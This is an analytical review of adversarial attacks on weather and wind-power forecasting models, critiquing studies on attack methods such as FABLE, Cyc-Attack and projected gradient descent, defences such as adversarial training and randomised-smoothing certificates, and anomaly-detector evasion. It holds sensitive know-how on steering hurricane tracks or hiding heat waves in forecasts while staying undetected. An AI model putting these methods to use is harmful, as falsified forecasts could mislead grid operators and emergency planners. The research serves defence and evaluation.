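Heinrich and colleagues also attacked one LSTM forecast with bounds of 0.15, 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations. The attacked forecast moved closer to the target as the bound grew, but got near it only at 3 standard deviations. That bound is 20 times the one in the main experiments and allows wind speed changes of about 10 metres per second. The altered wind speeds often had the same shape as the forecast they produced. For example, the attacker had to feed the LSTM rising wind speeds to make it predict rising power.

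Researchers usually call an altered input adversarial if the right answer has stayed the same but the model's answer has changed. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a few pixels change. In regression, however, the right answer can change along with the input. Nguyen and Raff assume in their experiments that a perturbation does not meaningfully change the true response. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is "not absolutely true" but assume it for simplicity, because they do not know the function that generated the data.

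For a change of 10 metres per second, the assumption clearly fails. If the real wind matched the altered data, the LSTM's forecast would be roughly right. The forecast is still wrong for the grid operator because the actual wind has not changed, but the error comes from the data, and a perfect model would make it too. More robust training cannot fix this without making the model unresponsive to real wind, so the operator has to protect the data or check it against another source.

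The trade-off curve of a physically correct model is therefore a better standard of comparison than a model whose forecast never changes. Even the perfect model's target error falls as the bound grows, because stronger wind produces more power. Any further drop in error below that curve comes from the flaws of the particular model under attack. By this standard, the LSTM in the example has little excess sensitivity and the CNN has a great deal. Heinrich and colleagues did not calculate such a curve, but their bound of 0.15 amounts to comparing the models with it at a single point.

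### Does the number of inputs explain the difference?

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the CNN is fragile because it has so many inputs. Many small changes can add up to a large effect, as in the linear models. They note that real forecasting systems also use maps of air pressure, temperature and humidity, which would give an attacker even more inputs to change.

Their experiment cannot test this explanation, because the two models differ in much more than the number of inputs:

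- The LSTM is a small network, with one layer of 32 units to read the past output and another to produce the forecast. The CNN is far deeper.
- The LSTM also uses 12 hours of measured output, which the attacker could not touch and which may hold the forecast in place. Every input to the CNN was open to attack.
- Each LSTM had about 16.5 months of hourly training data, or roughly 12,000 hours. Each CNN had about 5.2 months, or roughly 3,800 hours, and so had far more inputs per forecast than examples to learn from.
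- The LSTM predicts the output of one farm in Australia, and the CNN predicts that of a whole country.

The study's results suggest that a large number of inputs is not enough to make a model fragile. The adversarially trained CNN takes the same 42,500 wind speeds as the ordinary one, yet its DRS is 0.85 or higher, so what the network learned from those inputs must matter a great deal. This agrees with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who found that the number of inputs has less effect when training penalises large gradients.

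In the published example, the attacker made the CNN predict rising power by increasing the wind speed in some places and reducing it in others. In a physically correct model, these changes would largely cancel, because more wind normally means more power. The CNN must have learned to respond to fine patterns in the maps that have little to do with total wind. Many inputs make such patterns possible, but a model that averaged the wind over the country would not respond to them, however many grid cells it used.

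A direct test would train the same network on the same German data with progressively coarser maps, and attack each version under the same bound. If the number of inputs is the cause, DRS should rise as the maps get coarser. More practically, Heinrich and colleagues suggest scaling up robust forecasts for several individual farms to a whole region, though nobody yet knows whether this would be as accurate as a forecast from weather maps.

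### Adversarial training

Adversarial training solves two nested problems. For each training example, an attack looks for the permitted perturbation that causes the largest error, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to reduce that error:

minimise over the model's parameters: average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

Heinrich and colleagues generated new perturbations at every training iteration, using the untargeted attack with a bound of 0.15, and trained only on the altered inputs. This made the CNN much harder to steer, as the table above shows. The attack was least effective when the target was the rising pattern, where it closed only about a tenth of the distance. Training included no targeted attacks, but reducing the model's sensitivity makes it harder to push towards any target.

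The protection has a cost when nobody is attacking:

| Model | Training | Error without attack | Error under untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Ordinary | 5.24% | 46.18% |
| CNN | Adversarial | 6.22% | 7.77% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 12.90% | 15.30% |
| LSTM | Adversarial | 13.24% | 14.99% |

Adversarial training raises the CNN's error on unattacked forecasts by almost a fifth, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If losses are proportional to these errors, it lowers the CNN's average error once attackers alter more than about one forecast in 40. For the LSTM, attackers would have to alter more than half of all forecasts, so an operator with a sound model would gain almost nothing from the defence.

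Part of the loss of accuracy may come from the training objective. Training alters the wind speed by up to 0.5 metres per second but keeps the original power output as the correct answer, so the model learns to ignore small differences in wind speed that would change the output.

Heinrich and colleagues still found individual forecasts on which targeted attacks succeeded despite the defence. They also tested the defended model only at the bound it was trained for, so its scores give only one point on the trade-off curve. They don't measure how well the model resists an attacker who can change the wind by, say, 1 metre per second.

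### Penalising unstable forecasts

Some defences penalise any response to a change in the input, which can prevent a regression model from learning the true relationship. Nguyen and Raff propose Adversarial Numerical Stability Regularization (ANSR), which penalises only responses larger than the training data justify.

For each training example x with true value y, the method finds the nearest other example, x′, with true value y′. The difference |y − y′| estimates how much the output may reasonably vary near x. The method then alters x at random many times, by no more than a set multiple of the distance between x and x′, and measures how far the forecast moves. A movement of up to |y − y′| adds nothing to the penalty, and a larger one adds its square. If a house is worth $20,000 and the most similar house in the data is worth $22,000, the model's valuation may move by up to $2,000 without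 penalty.

The allowance varies by region because the true relationship is steeper in some regions than in others. A single limit for the whole model would have to be loose enough for the steepest region, which would leave the flatter ones unprotected.

Nguyen and Raff tested small networks on six tasks, using untargeted attacks that could change each normalised input by at most 0.1. The table gives mean squared errors.

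| Task | No attack, undefended | No attack, ANSR | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, ANSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 14.7 | 14.8 | 48.9 | 25.0 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 | 252 | 2,010 | 287 |
| Position of CT scan slices | 94.1 | 145 | 522 | 321 |
| Malware risk | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.322 | 0.251 |
| Ship compressor wear | 0.00034 | 0.00031 | 0.0173 | 0.0118 |
| Ship turbine wear | 0.00014 | 0.00016 | 0.0132 | 0.0127 |

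The defence works most clearly on house prices, where it halves the error under attack and barely raises the everyday error. For CT scans, it reduces the error under attack by 39 per cent but raises the everyday error by 54 per cent. The error on the murder data improves sevenfold, mostly because ANSR produced a more accurate model, not because it made the model more robust. The undefended model was already poor without an attack, and the attack made it only 9 per cent worse. For turbine wear, the improvement is smaller than the variation between repeated training runs.

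ANSR measures stability with random changes, which may miss the rare directions that an attacker would choose, as Nguyen and Raff recognise. Heinrich and colleagues tried 100 random perturbations on each of the German CNN's forecasts and kept the most damaging, yet the average error stayed at about 5.2 per cent, while projected gradient descent raised it to 46 per cent. A penalty based on random changes might correct little in such a model. The six tasks had between 13 and 482 inputs, so results on them do not show whether ANSR would work on weather maps.

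Later training methods also use the idea of keeping predictions close for nearby inputs. One example is the objective that *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes to replace squared error.

### Certificates for regression

Adversarial training and ANSR make attacks harder but provide no guarantee. A certificate guarantees that no perturbation up to a certain size can move a particular forecast by more than a stated tolerance. Certification methods for classifiers often prove that the predicted category does not change. In 2018, Nguyen and Raff could not see how to adapt these methods to regression, where the output must change.

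Researchers have since adapted one of them, randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and uses the average as the forecast:

g(x) = average of f(x + e), where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Averaging smooths the sharp local slopes that attackers exploit, and *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) points out that it requires no retraining. It also makes a guarantee possible, because the noisy copies of x and x + δ come from overlapping distributions. If δ is small compared with σ, these distributions are almost the same, so the model's average outputs over them cannot differ much unless its outputs vary enormously.

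Early certificates for regression, in *RS-Reg* (2024) and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024), estimate how often the noisy outputs fall inside an acceptable range. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), Zhang and Frank argue that this discards information about the model's slope, and that the earlier guarantees centre on the original model's prediction although the defender uses the smoothed one.

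Zhang and Frank measure two properties of the model around x, the variance C of its noisy outputs and the size G of the smoothed model's gradient. They then work out which model with these properties would be easiest to manipulate. For a perturbation with an L2 size of R, the largest possible shift in the smoothed forecast is:

Δ(R) = √(C − σ²G²) × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R × G

The last term is the shift along the known slope, and the rest allows for curvature that the two measurements cannot rule out. If the defender measures only the variance, the limit is √C × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1). This limit is looser because all of the variation might come from a steep slope in the attacker's chosen direction.

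These formulas put a floor under the trade-off curve. If no perturbation of size ε can move the forecast by more than Δ(ε), the target error cannot fall below |t − g(x)| − Δ(ε). Take a forecast that is 0.30 from the target, with σ = 0.5, C = 0.01 and G = 0.05:

| L2 bound | Largest shift, variance only | Largest shift, variance and gradient | Lowest possible target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.292 |
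| 0.3 | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.259 |
| 0.5 | 0.131 | 0.107 | 0.193 |
| 0.8 | 0.345 | 0.336 | 0 (no guarantee) |

The floor is high for small perturbations but drops quickly as they grow, and it disappears at a bound of 0.8. An attack of that size might still fail, but these two measurements cannot rule out its success.

### How much the certificates cover

Zhang and Frank tested their method on a network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, the certified perturbation size averaged 0.210, compared with 0.120 for the method of Rekavandi and colleagues. On a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of six years, the averages were 2.15 and 0.82 respectively. A perturbation of size 2.15 spread evenly over a photograph's 12,288 colour values changes each by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five of the usual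 255 brightness levels.

The certificates were also compared with real attacks on 100 digits. For 82 of them, projected gradient descent found a perturbation that shifted the estimate by more than the tolerance. These perturbations averaged 3.4 times the certified size. If the certificates are correct, the smallest successful perturbation for each of these digits lies between the certified size and the size the attack found. Either the certificates are too cautious or the attacks were too weak, and the comparison cannot show which.

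In two cases the certificate was wrong, because the attack succeeded with a perturbation smaller than the certified size. The formula is exact, but the defender has to estimate C and G from a limited number of noisy samples, and Zhang and Frank approximate the uncertainty in a way that is strictly valid only for very large samples. For the other 18 digits, the attack found no successful perturbation up to a size of 5, and they count these certificates as definitely correct. The failed attack doesn't prove this, since a stronger one might have succeeded.

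In the wind power results, the successful attacks on the ordinary CNN prove that it is vulnerable. The high scores of the LSTM and the adversarially trained CNN are weaker evidence that those models are robust, because a better search might have come closer to the target. The evidence is stronger for the LSTM than for the adversarially trained CNN, because the attacker has only eight numbers to search over and the inputs that finally worked made physical sense. A defence can also make gradients less useful to an attacker without making the model much safer, as happened with defensive distillation, so the adversarially trained CNN needs testing with other attacks.

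A certificate could settle the matter, but existing ones cover changes far too small for weather maps, where the bound of 0.15 allows an L2 size of about 31. The average certified size for the age estimates is 2.15, which on a weather map would guarantee protection only against changes of about 0.01 standard deviations to every wind speed, or roughly 0.03 metres per second.

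## Moving one part of a forecast and leaving the rest alone

A weather model forecasts many places and times at once, and an attacker usually wants to change the forecast for only some of them. If he wants a false forecast of heavy rain in Iowa, a false heat wave in Texas doesn't help him and gives forecasters another reason to distrust the map. So besides getting close to the target and keeping the input change small, he tries to leave the rest of the forecast unchanged.

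### Two errors instead of one

Deng and colleagues divide the forecast accordingly. The attacker picks a set S of places and times and gives each a target value. Everywhere else, the target is the original forecast. With i numbering the individual outputs, the two errors are:

target error = sum of |fᵢ(x + δ) − tᵢ| over outputs in S

off-target error = sum of |fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x)| over outputs outside S

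Off-target error measures departure from the original forecast, not from the weather that follows.

Because both errors are sums, their sizes depend on how many outputs they cover. An attack on one city in the North American model has 12 target values, one for each day, and 15,828 other values. On the temperature data, FABLE's off-target error of 1.31 is larger than its target error of 0.37, but it averages less than 0.0001 standard deviations per value, compared with 0.03 per target value. Off-target errors are therefore only comparable between attacks on the same forecast.

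FABLE minimises one distance between the whole attacked forecast and the whole target, so it does not weigh the two errors separately. The distance squares the differences, so a single miss of 0.3 counts as much as 900 misses of 0.01, although the small misses add up to 9. The search can therefore leave a lot of faint disturbance across the map while it works on a few large misses in the target. An attacker who cared more about one error than the other could give each its own weight.

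### The price of holding a second output still

In the earlier three-station example, the attacker needed a perturbation with an L2 size of 3.24 to raise a town's forecast from 10 degrees to 12. Suppose the model also forecasts a second town, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the same stations. The smallest perturbation that achieves the first town's target, (2.63, 1.58, 1.05), also raises the second town's forecast by about 1.53 degrees.

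To hold the second forecast still, the attacker has to satisfy two equations:

0.5δ₁ + 0.3δ₂ + 0.2δ₃ = 2

0.2δ₁ + 0.3δ₂ + 0.5δ₃ = 0

The smallest input change that works is about (4.38, 0.90, −2.29). Its L2 size is 5.02, 55 per cent larger than before. The attacker raises the first station's input further, because the first town depends on it most, and lowers the third station's input to cancel the effect on the second town. Under the L-infinity norm, the required size rises from 2 to 3.33.

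He can also accept some spillover:

| Rise in the second forecast | Smallest L2 size |
|---|---|
| 1.53 (no restriction) | 3.24 |
| 1.00 | 3.50 |
| 0.50 | 4.14 |
| 0 | 5.02 |

Reducing the spillover onto the second forecast from 1.53 to 1.00 degrees adds only 0.26 to the perturbation, while reducing it from 0.5 degrees to zero adds 0.88. If the perturbation is limited to 3.24, the attacker can either hit the target exactly and move the second forecast by 1.53, or keep the second forecast unchanged and miss the target by 0.71.

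How much larger the perturbation must be depends on how similar the two towns' weights are. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 0.29/0.38 ≈ 0.76 here. Keeping the second output fixed multiplies the perturbation's L2 size by 1/√(1 − c²). The perturbation doesn't have to grow if c is 0, but it has to be about seven times as large if c is 0.99. Forecasts for nearby places usually depend on much the same inputs, so an attacker should find the forecasts right next to the target hardest to keep unchanged.

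Each additional output that must stay fixed adds another equation. With three stations, there is normally exactly one way to move the target forecast by the desired amount while keeping the forecasts for two other towns fixed, and no way to do it while keeping three fixed. The North American model has 15,840 inputs and 15,840 outputs. If it were linear, normally at most one perturbation would move the target as desired and leave every other output exactly unchanged, and that perturbation could be enormous. An attacker does better to keep changes to the other outputs small than to rule them out.

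### Restricting the input or ignoring the spillover

In one attack on FourCastNet, Arif and colleagues tried to keep the effect local by altering only temperatures in a patch over South America, about 6 per cent of the grid. On their maps, the changes to the 24-hour forecast stay in that region, though the paper gives no figure for off-target error. But the forecast within the region still did not resemble the target. They suggest the cause is spatial mixing, in which conditions elsewhere also affect the region's forecast and dilute the local change. The attacker in the linear example would have the same difficulty if he could alter only the first station, since he needs the third to cancel the spillover.

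Confining the attack to a patch also concentrated its changes there. Arif and colleagues found that the attack's overall size was only about a tenth that of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, but the noise affects all 20 weather variables over the whole globe. If the attack changed only temperature within the patch, its typical change to each value there was about 0.59, or twice that of the noise.

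Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, took the opposite approach, allowing small input changes over the whole globe to alter the forecast in one region, with no penalty on changes to the forecast elsewhere. They attacked GenCast, a Google model that makes each forecast by gradually removing noise from a random starting map. In one test, they tried to hide the European heat wave of 2006 by minimising the predicted temperature in its eastern part. The predicted heat disappeared from neighbouring areas too. Because the attack had no target temperature, it also overshot, producing predictions of 5 to 10 degrees Celsius around the North Sea. They note that an attacker could avoid this by setting one.

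Whether the spillover is a drawback depends on what the attacker wanted to happen outside the target region. If he meant to leave the neighbouring areas alone, their cooling is off-target error. But it may have helped him, since a heat wave that stopped abruptly at the edge of a rectangle would look odd.

Imgrund and colleagues attacked a forecast of Hurricane Katrina by minimising the predicted wind speed at the original landfall site near New Orleans and maximising it at another location. The predicted storm track moved to the new site. Air pressures in the forecast also changed, although the attack's objective contained only wind speed.

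### FABLE against five other attacks

Deng and colleagues compared FABLE, which penalises changes to coarse and fine patterns in the input, with five other attacks. They adapted all of them to aim at the same targets:

- The **noise attack** keeps the best of several random perturbations.
- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, changes every input by one step of the same size.
- **TAAOWPF**, the wind power attack by Heinrich and colleagues, takes many such steps.
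- **STPGD**, originally an attack on traffic forecasts, takes the same steps but only at the locations where the gradient is strongest, here three-quarters of the grid.
- **ALA**, originally an attack on renewable energy forecasts, uses Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step for each input according to recent gradients.

The table gives the results for the two temperature datasets, in standardised units. Lower is better for the attacker in every column.

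| Attack | North America: target error | Off-target error | Size | Global: target error | Off-target error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.375 | 1.31 | 0.0140 | 3.05 | 21.6 | 0.0087 |
| ALA | 0.363 | 2.40 | 0.0149 | 0.63 | 14.5 | 0.0207 |
| TAAOWPF | 0.411 | 9.75 | 0.0348 | 0.69 | 36.6 | 0.0210 |
| STPGD | 0.424 | 8.08 | 0.0273 | 6.09 | 52.4 | 0.0226 |
| Noise | 2.215 | 288 | 0.0622 | 37.6 | 6,237 | 0.1709 |
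| FGSM | 0.751 | 1,496 | 0.1000 | 21.3 | 3,003 | 0.1000 |

On the North American data, ALA beats TAAOWPF on all three measures, so an attacker who switches from TAAOWPF to ALA faces no trade-off. TAAOWPF is less efficient, probably because its equal steps waste perturbation on inputs that hardly matter, as in the EEG study. Adam takes smaller steps when the gradient keeps changing direction, so it can settle closer to a solution.

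On this dataset, FABLE and ALA each dominate the other four attacks, but neither dominates the other. FABLE's target error is 3 per cent higher than ALA's, but its off-target error is 45 per cent lower and its perturbation is 6 per cent smaller. An attacker therefore has to choose between them, unless someone finds an attack that beats both.

Off-target error needs its own column because FGSM would look fairly successful on target error alone. FGSM has only a third of the noise attack's target error, but it disturbs the rest of the forecast more than 1,100 times as much as FABLE does.

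On the global data, STPGD's target error is almost nine times TAAOWPF's. Both methods take the same kind of step, so STPGD's error seems to be larger because it leaves out a quarter of the grid, including inputs that the attacker needed. Leaving out that quarter also did not make the perturbation smaller.

FABLE's global result is harder to interpret. Its perturbation is less than half the size of ALA's, but its target error is almost five times as high and its off-target error about one and a half times as high. The published totals do not show where the off-target error is. If it were spread evenly, it would be only about 0.02 kelvin per value for FABLE and 0.01 for ALA. If all of FABLE's fell on the 16 grid cells surrounding the target area, each value there would be off by about 2.4 kelvin.

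FABLE has a smaller off-target error than the other gradient-based attacks on three of the four datasets, but on global temperature ALA's is smaller. This contradicts Deng and colleagues' claim that FABLE's error is "consistently" smaller.

They also rank the attacks by how often each scores best across four datasets and five measures. FABLE comes first with 11 of the 20 best scores, but none of the 11 is for target error. Three are for off-target error, and the other eight are for how little the attack changes the input or how well it keeps the input's natural patterns. The count also ignores the size of the differences, so a 6 per cent lead counts as much as a fivefold one. The results support calling FABLE the least conspicuous of these attacks, but not the most accurate.

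FABLE used the same penalty weight on every dataset, and a lower weight might have brought the forecasts closer to the global temperature targets. A researcher could test this by lowering the weight until FABLE's perturbation is as large as ALA's, then comparing the two target errors. Without that test, we can't tell whether FABLE's target error is higher because its perturbation is smaller or because of a weakness in its search.

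### What doing nothing would score

On the precipitation data, FABLE's target error is 69.4, no better than the 69.0 from random noise, because both figures vary by almost 0.9 between runs. ALA and TAAOWPF reach 63.0. FABLE's off-target error is 61, against 147 for ALA, and its perturbation is about a third as large. It is unclear from this comparison whether FABLE makes a favourable trade-off or barely moves the forecast towards the target.

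A row for no attack would help distinguish the two. Its perturbation size and off-target error would both be zero, and its target error would be the original gap between forecast and target, which Deng and colleagues do not report. An attack that leaves the target error at or above this gap is worse than no attack, because it changes the input without bringing the forecast closer to the target.

The noise results give a rough estimate of the original gap between the forecast and the target. On the precipitation data, noise changed the forecast values outside the target by 5,143 in total, or about 0.32 each. If it changed the 12 target values by a similar amount, it changed the target error by at most about 3.9, which puts the original gap between about 65 and 73. By this estimate, the best attacks closed at most about a seventh of the gap, and FABLE closed at most a twentieth and perhaps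 none.

The same calculation for North American temperature gives an original gap of 2.0 to 2.4. FABLE and ALA therefore each closed more than four-fifths of the gap, and the small difference between their target errors matters little.

The precipitation targets may explain the poor results. The extreme targets ranged from the 95th percentile, 0.44 kilograms per square metre, to the highest value on record, 10.19. If Deng and colleagues drew evenly from this range, half of these targets were above 5.3, about five times the 99th percentile. A model trained on almost no examples of so much rain may not predict it for any reasonably small input change.

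### When a yes-or-no detector reads the forecast

People sometimes act on the output of a second program that processes the forecast. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) studies this for tropical cyclones. Its attack, Cyc-Attack, alters forecasts by Google DeepMind's GraphCast so that a program called TempestExtremes outputs a false storm track.

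TempestExtremes uses fixed rules to find points of low air pressure with a warm core above them and link these points into a track if each is within 8 degrees of the last. It reports the track only if the storm lasts at least 54 hours and has winds of at least 10 metres per second at ten or more time steps.

These rules change what counts as a successful attack. Suppose a forecast contains a false storm that meets every other condition and has winds of 10.1 metres per second at exactly ten steps. The program reports a track, but if the wind at one step drops to 9.9, the whole track disappears, although the forecast has barely changed. Raising every wind to 20 gains the attacker nothing more. The target is now a set of forecasts with a sharp boundary, as in an attack on a classifier, and the attacker needs only the forecast in that set that requires the smallest input change. A forecast numerically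 close to the storm the attacker had in mind can fail while a more distant one succeeds. Erasing a storm should also be easier than inventing one, because the attacker has to break only one necessary condition to remove a track but must meet all of them to create one.

Fixed rules also give the attacker no useful gradient, so Deng and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate TempestExtremes and estimate the probability of a cyclone at each location. This was difficult because cyclones are so rare. The test maps had 578 cyclone locations among 41.7 million. A network trained on the exact locations found 99 per cent of them but raised about 280,000 false alarms. When they widened each location into a small disc for training, the network found 81 per cent and raised roughly 8,000 false alarms, mostly close to real storms.

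Cyc-Attack follows this network's gradient. It takes full steps along the desired track and smaller steps further away, and it penalises changes far from the track. The network can wrongly show a location as already matching the target, so the attack gives such locations extra weight to avoid stopping too early.

Each false track starts where the original one did and gradually veers away, while any other storms in the forecast should stay where they are. The attack succeeds if at least half of the target track's points lie within a distance of 2 (presumably degrees) of a track that TempestExtremes reports. A reported track that shares no points with the target counts as a false alarm, which is this study's nearest equivalent to off-target error.

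Deng and colleagues tested three-day forecasts of cyclones from 2019 to 2024 and nine-and-a-half-day forecasts of ten major storms. The other attacks used the same imitation network. AOWF adapts the attack by Imgrund and colleagues.

| Attack | 2019–2024: target track reported | False alarms | Size | Major storms: target track reported | False alarms | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc-Attack | 56% | 5% | 0.0003 | 75% | 8% | 0.0002 |
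| ALA | 32% | 14% | 0.0459 | 22% | 59% | 0.0466 |
| AOWF | 30% | 15% | 0.0449 | 10% | 70% | 0.0499 |
| TAAOWPF | 10% | 60% | 0.1752 | 2% | 88% | 0.1948 |

Cyc-Attack dominates the other three on both datasets, so these results show no trade-off among hitting the track, avoiding false alarms and keeping the change small. Most of its advantage comes from staying near the track. Without the distance weighting, its success rate on the major storms fell from 75 to 3 per cent, and its perturbation became about a thousand times larger.

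The average size is tiny because most of the globe hardly changes. Near the track, the bound allowed changes of up to 10 standard deviations. Tightening it shows a trade-off within Cyc-Attack itself:

| Bound (standard deviations) | Target locations reproduced | Target tracks reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 75% |
| 5 | 54% | 46% |
| 1 | 36% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 14% |

Halving the bound from 10 to 5 hardly affects the share of individual locations that the attack reproduces, but it cuts the share of successful tracks by more than a third. This can happen because a track succeeds only if the attack reproduces half its locations, so a track just above that threshold fails after losing one or two. Chance may also play a part, because the published rates seem to be based on only 20 to 30 tracks (75 per cent would be 18 out of 24).

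These sizes are not comparable with FABLE's, because Cyc-Attack changes GraphCast's forecast rather than the weather data GraphCast receives. An attacker who can change only the input data must then run an ordinary regression attack with the altered forecast as its target. Deng and colleagues tried this on one storm, Hurricane Delta, using projected gradient descent. The attack came close enough to the altered forecast to remove the original track, but not close enough for TempestExtremes to detect the full target track.

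## Why a small change is not always a plausible one

A norm measures how much an attacker changed the data, but not whether the altered data could pass for real weather. A forecaster might accept a map that is one degree too warm across a whole region, but would probably question one on which neighbouring towns alternate between one degree too warm and one degree too cold, although the two perturbations are equally large.

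### Four meanings of "small"

Researchers call a perturbation small for at least four reasons:

- It has a low norm.
- It is sparse, meaning that it alters few values.
- It stays within measurement error, so it is no larger than the mistakes that instruments make anyway.
- It is realistic, so nearby places and successive hours still resemble each other as they do in real data.

A perturbation can be small in one of these ways and conspicuous in another. Suppose a thermometer reads 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 degrees over six hours. The table shows three perturbations with the same L2 size of 2.45. Its last column gives the lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading follows the one before. The original readings have an autocorrelation of 0.50.

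| Perturbation | Altered readings | Values changed | Largest change | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every hour by 1 | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Raise and lower by 1 in turn | 11, 10, 13, 12, 15, 14 | 6 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Raise the third hour only | 10, 11, 14.45, 13, 14, 15 | 1 | 2.45 | 0.26 |

The first two perturbations are also the same size under the L1 and L-infinity norms, but the first keeps the pattern exactly while the second nearly halves the autocorrelation. The third changes the fewest values, but it is the only one that exceeds measurement error if the thermometer is normally accurate to within 1.5 degrees.

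The most plausible perturbation also depends on how someone checks the data. Comparing the six-hour average with a nearby thermometer's could expose the uniform rise, which shifts the average by a full degree, but would miss the alternating change, which leaves the average unchanged.

### Measuring whether the patterns survive

To score realism, Deng and colleagues compare the altered input with the original in space and in time. Their spatial measure uses Moran's I, a standard statistic that is high when nearby places have similar values:

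I = (N / W) × Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here N is the number of places, x̄ is their average value, and wᵢⱼ is a weight for each pair of places, equal to one divided by the distance between them. W is the sum of these weights. The temporal measure uses autocorrelations like those in the table, for gaps of one time step, two time steps and so on. The two scores are:

R_S = average over time steps of |I(altered map) − I(original map)|

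R_T = average over places and gaps of |autocorrelation(altered) − autocorrelation(original)|

A score of zero means that the perturbation left the statistic unchanged.

The norm is not a good guide to realism, since FABLE made the smallest perturbations on all four datasets but had the best spatial score on only one. On precipitation, the perturbation from the one-step attack FGSM was two-thirds larger than FABLE's (0.075 against 0.045) but changed Moran's I less (0.011 against 0.019). On North American temperature, FABLE's perturbation was 60 per cent smaller than that of the wind power attack, TAAOWPF, but its spatial score was only 6 per cent better.

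These scores also miss some implausible changes. Both subtract the average, so adding 20 degrees at every place and hour would give a perfect zero on each. Because they summarise a whole map or series, a few absurd values among thousands of normal ones can have little effect on them. Each score is calculated for one variable at a time, so it cannot detect a temperature that is inconsistent with the air pressure. Deng and colleagues describe consistency across several variables as a challenge for future work.

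### Separating coarse changes from fine ones

FABLE tries to preserve realism by treating broad patterns and local detail differently. It separates them with a wavelet transform, which in its simplest form, the Haar transform, replaces each pair of neighbouring values a and b with two new numbers:

coarse = (a + b) / √2

fine = (a − b) / √2

Readings of 10 and 12 give a coarse component of about 15.6 and a fine component of about −1.4. Raising both readings by 1 changes only the coarse component, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes only the fine component. The two components determine the original pair exactly.

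FABLE applies this step along time, latitude and longitude, which produces eight components. One is coarse in all three dimensions, one is fine in all three, and six are mixed. The attack searches for changes to these components and generally penalises changes to the coarser ones more heavily, on the reasoning that they carry the overall shape of the weather.

It is unclear whether the attack changes the coarsest component. Deng and colleagues leave it out of the penalty in most of their tests, which, taken literally, would let it change freely. But they attribute the attack's speed to not perturbing this component, even though their published algorithm updates all eight components.

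Of five sets of penalty weights compared on North American temperature, the one that most favoured fine changes gave the smallest perturbations and the best realism scores, but a worse target error. Realism therefore trades off against reaching the target, much as a low norm does. The results do not show how much of the added error is due to realism itself, because the perturbations became smaller and more realistic at the same time.

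It is also doubtful that the wavelets account for FABLE's realism. With the penalty switched off, FABLE still searches over coarse and fine components, but its perturbation was twice as large as that of ALA, which uses the same optimiser directly on the data. It also changed Moran's I three times as much. The improvement came when the penalty was increased. Deng and colleagues did not test ALA with an ordinary penalty on perturbation size, which would have been a useful comparison. They did try three more elaborate wavelets in place of the Haar transform, but these made little difference to perturbation size or realism.

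### What the two theorems prove

Deng and colleagues support their preference for fine changes with two theorems about a single series of values.

The first theorem concerns autocorrelation. It applies when the absolute values of the fine components sum to no more than those of the coarse components, and the attacker can change each component by at most a fixed amount. Under these conditions, changes to the fine components can disturb the autocorrelations at most as much as changes to the coarse components can.

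The proof has a gap. It derives an upper bound on the disturbance from each kind of change, shows that the bound for fine changes is smaller, and then treats both bounds as values an attacker can reach. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller maximum. The series (√2, 0, 0, −√2) is a counterexample. Its coarse components are 1 and −1 and its fine components are 1 and 1, so the assumption holds. If each component may change by 0.1, fine changes can disturb the autocorrelations by a total of 1.05, and coarse changes by at most 1.04.

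This violation is tiny, and the example only just satisfies the assumption. The theorem's conclusion may hold nearly always in real weather data, where the coarse components are usually much larger. The theorem also differs from the experiments in that it does not subtract the new average after the attack. It therefore counts a uniform rise as a disturbance, although such a rise does not affect the measured scores. In the thermometer example, the uniform rise is a purely coarse change and the alternating one is purely fine, yet only the fine change damages the measured autocorrelation.

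The second theorem states that if the change to the fine components is no larger than the change to the coarse ones, it moves the series no further from the original than the coarse change does. The Haar transform preserves L2 size, so a change to the components is exactly as large as the resulting change to the data, and the theorem's conclusion largely repeats its assumption. Deng and colleagues justify that assumption by supposing that an attack changes each component roughly in proportion to its magnitude, which would make the fine changes smaller. But FABLE is designed to allow larger changes to the fine components.

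Neither theorem involves the forecasting model or bounds the target error, so neither shows whether an attack confined to fine changes would reach its target.

### Does a smaller perturbation escape detection?

Checking which perturbations a detector catches is a direct test of whether the norm matters. Deng and colleagues ran three standard anomaly detectors on the inputs each attack produced from the ERA5 global temperature data. The detector based on principal component analysis (PCA) learns the main ways normal data vary and flags inputs that depart from them. Local Outlier Factor (LOF) flags inputs that lie in sparser surroundings than their neighbours. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags inputs that end up alone after few splits.

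The table gives each detector's F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that an attacker had altered, and recall is the share of altered inputs that the detector flagged.

| Attack | Perturbation size | PCA-based | LOF | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.0087 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| ALA | 0.0207 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
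| TAAOWPF | 0.0210 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
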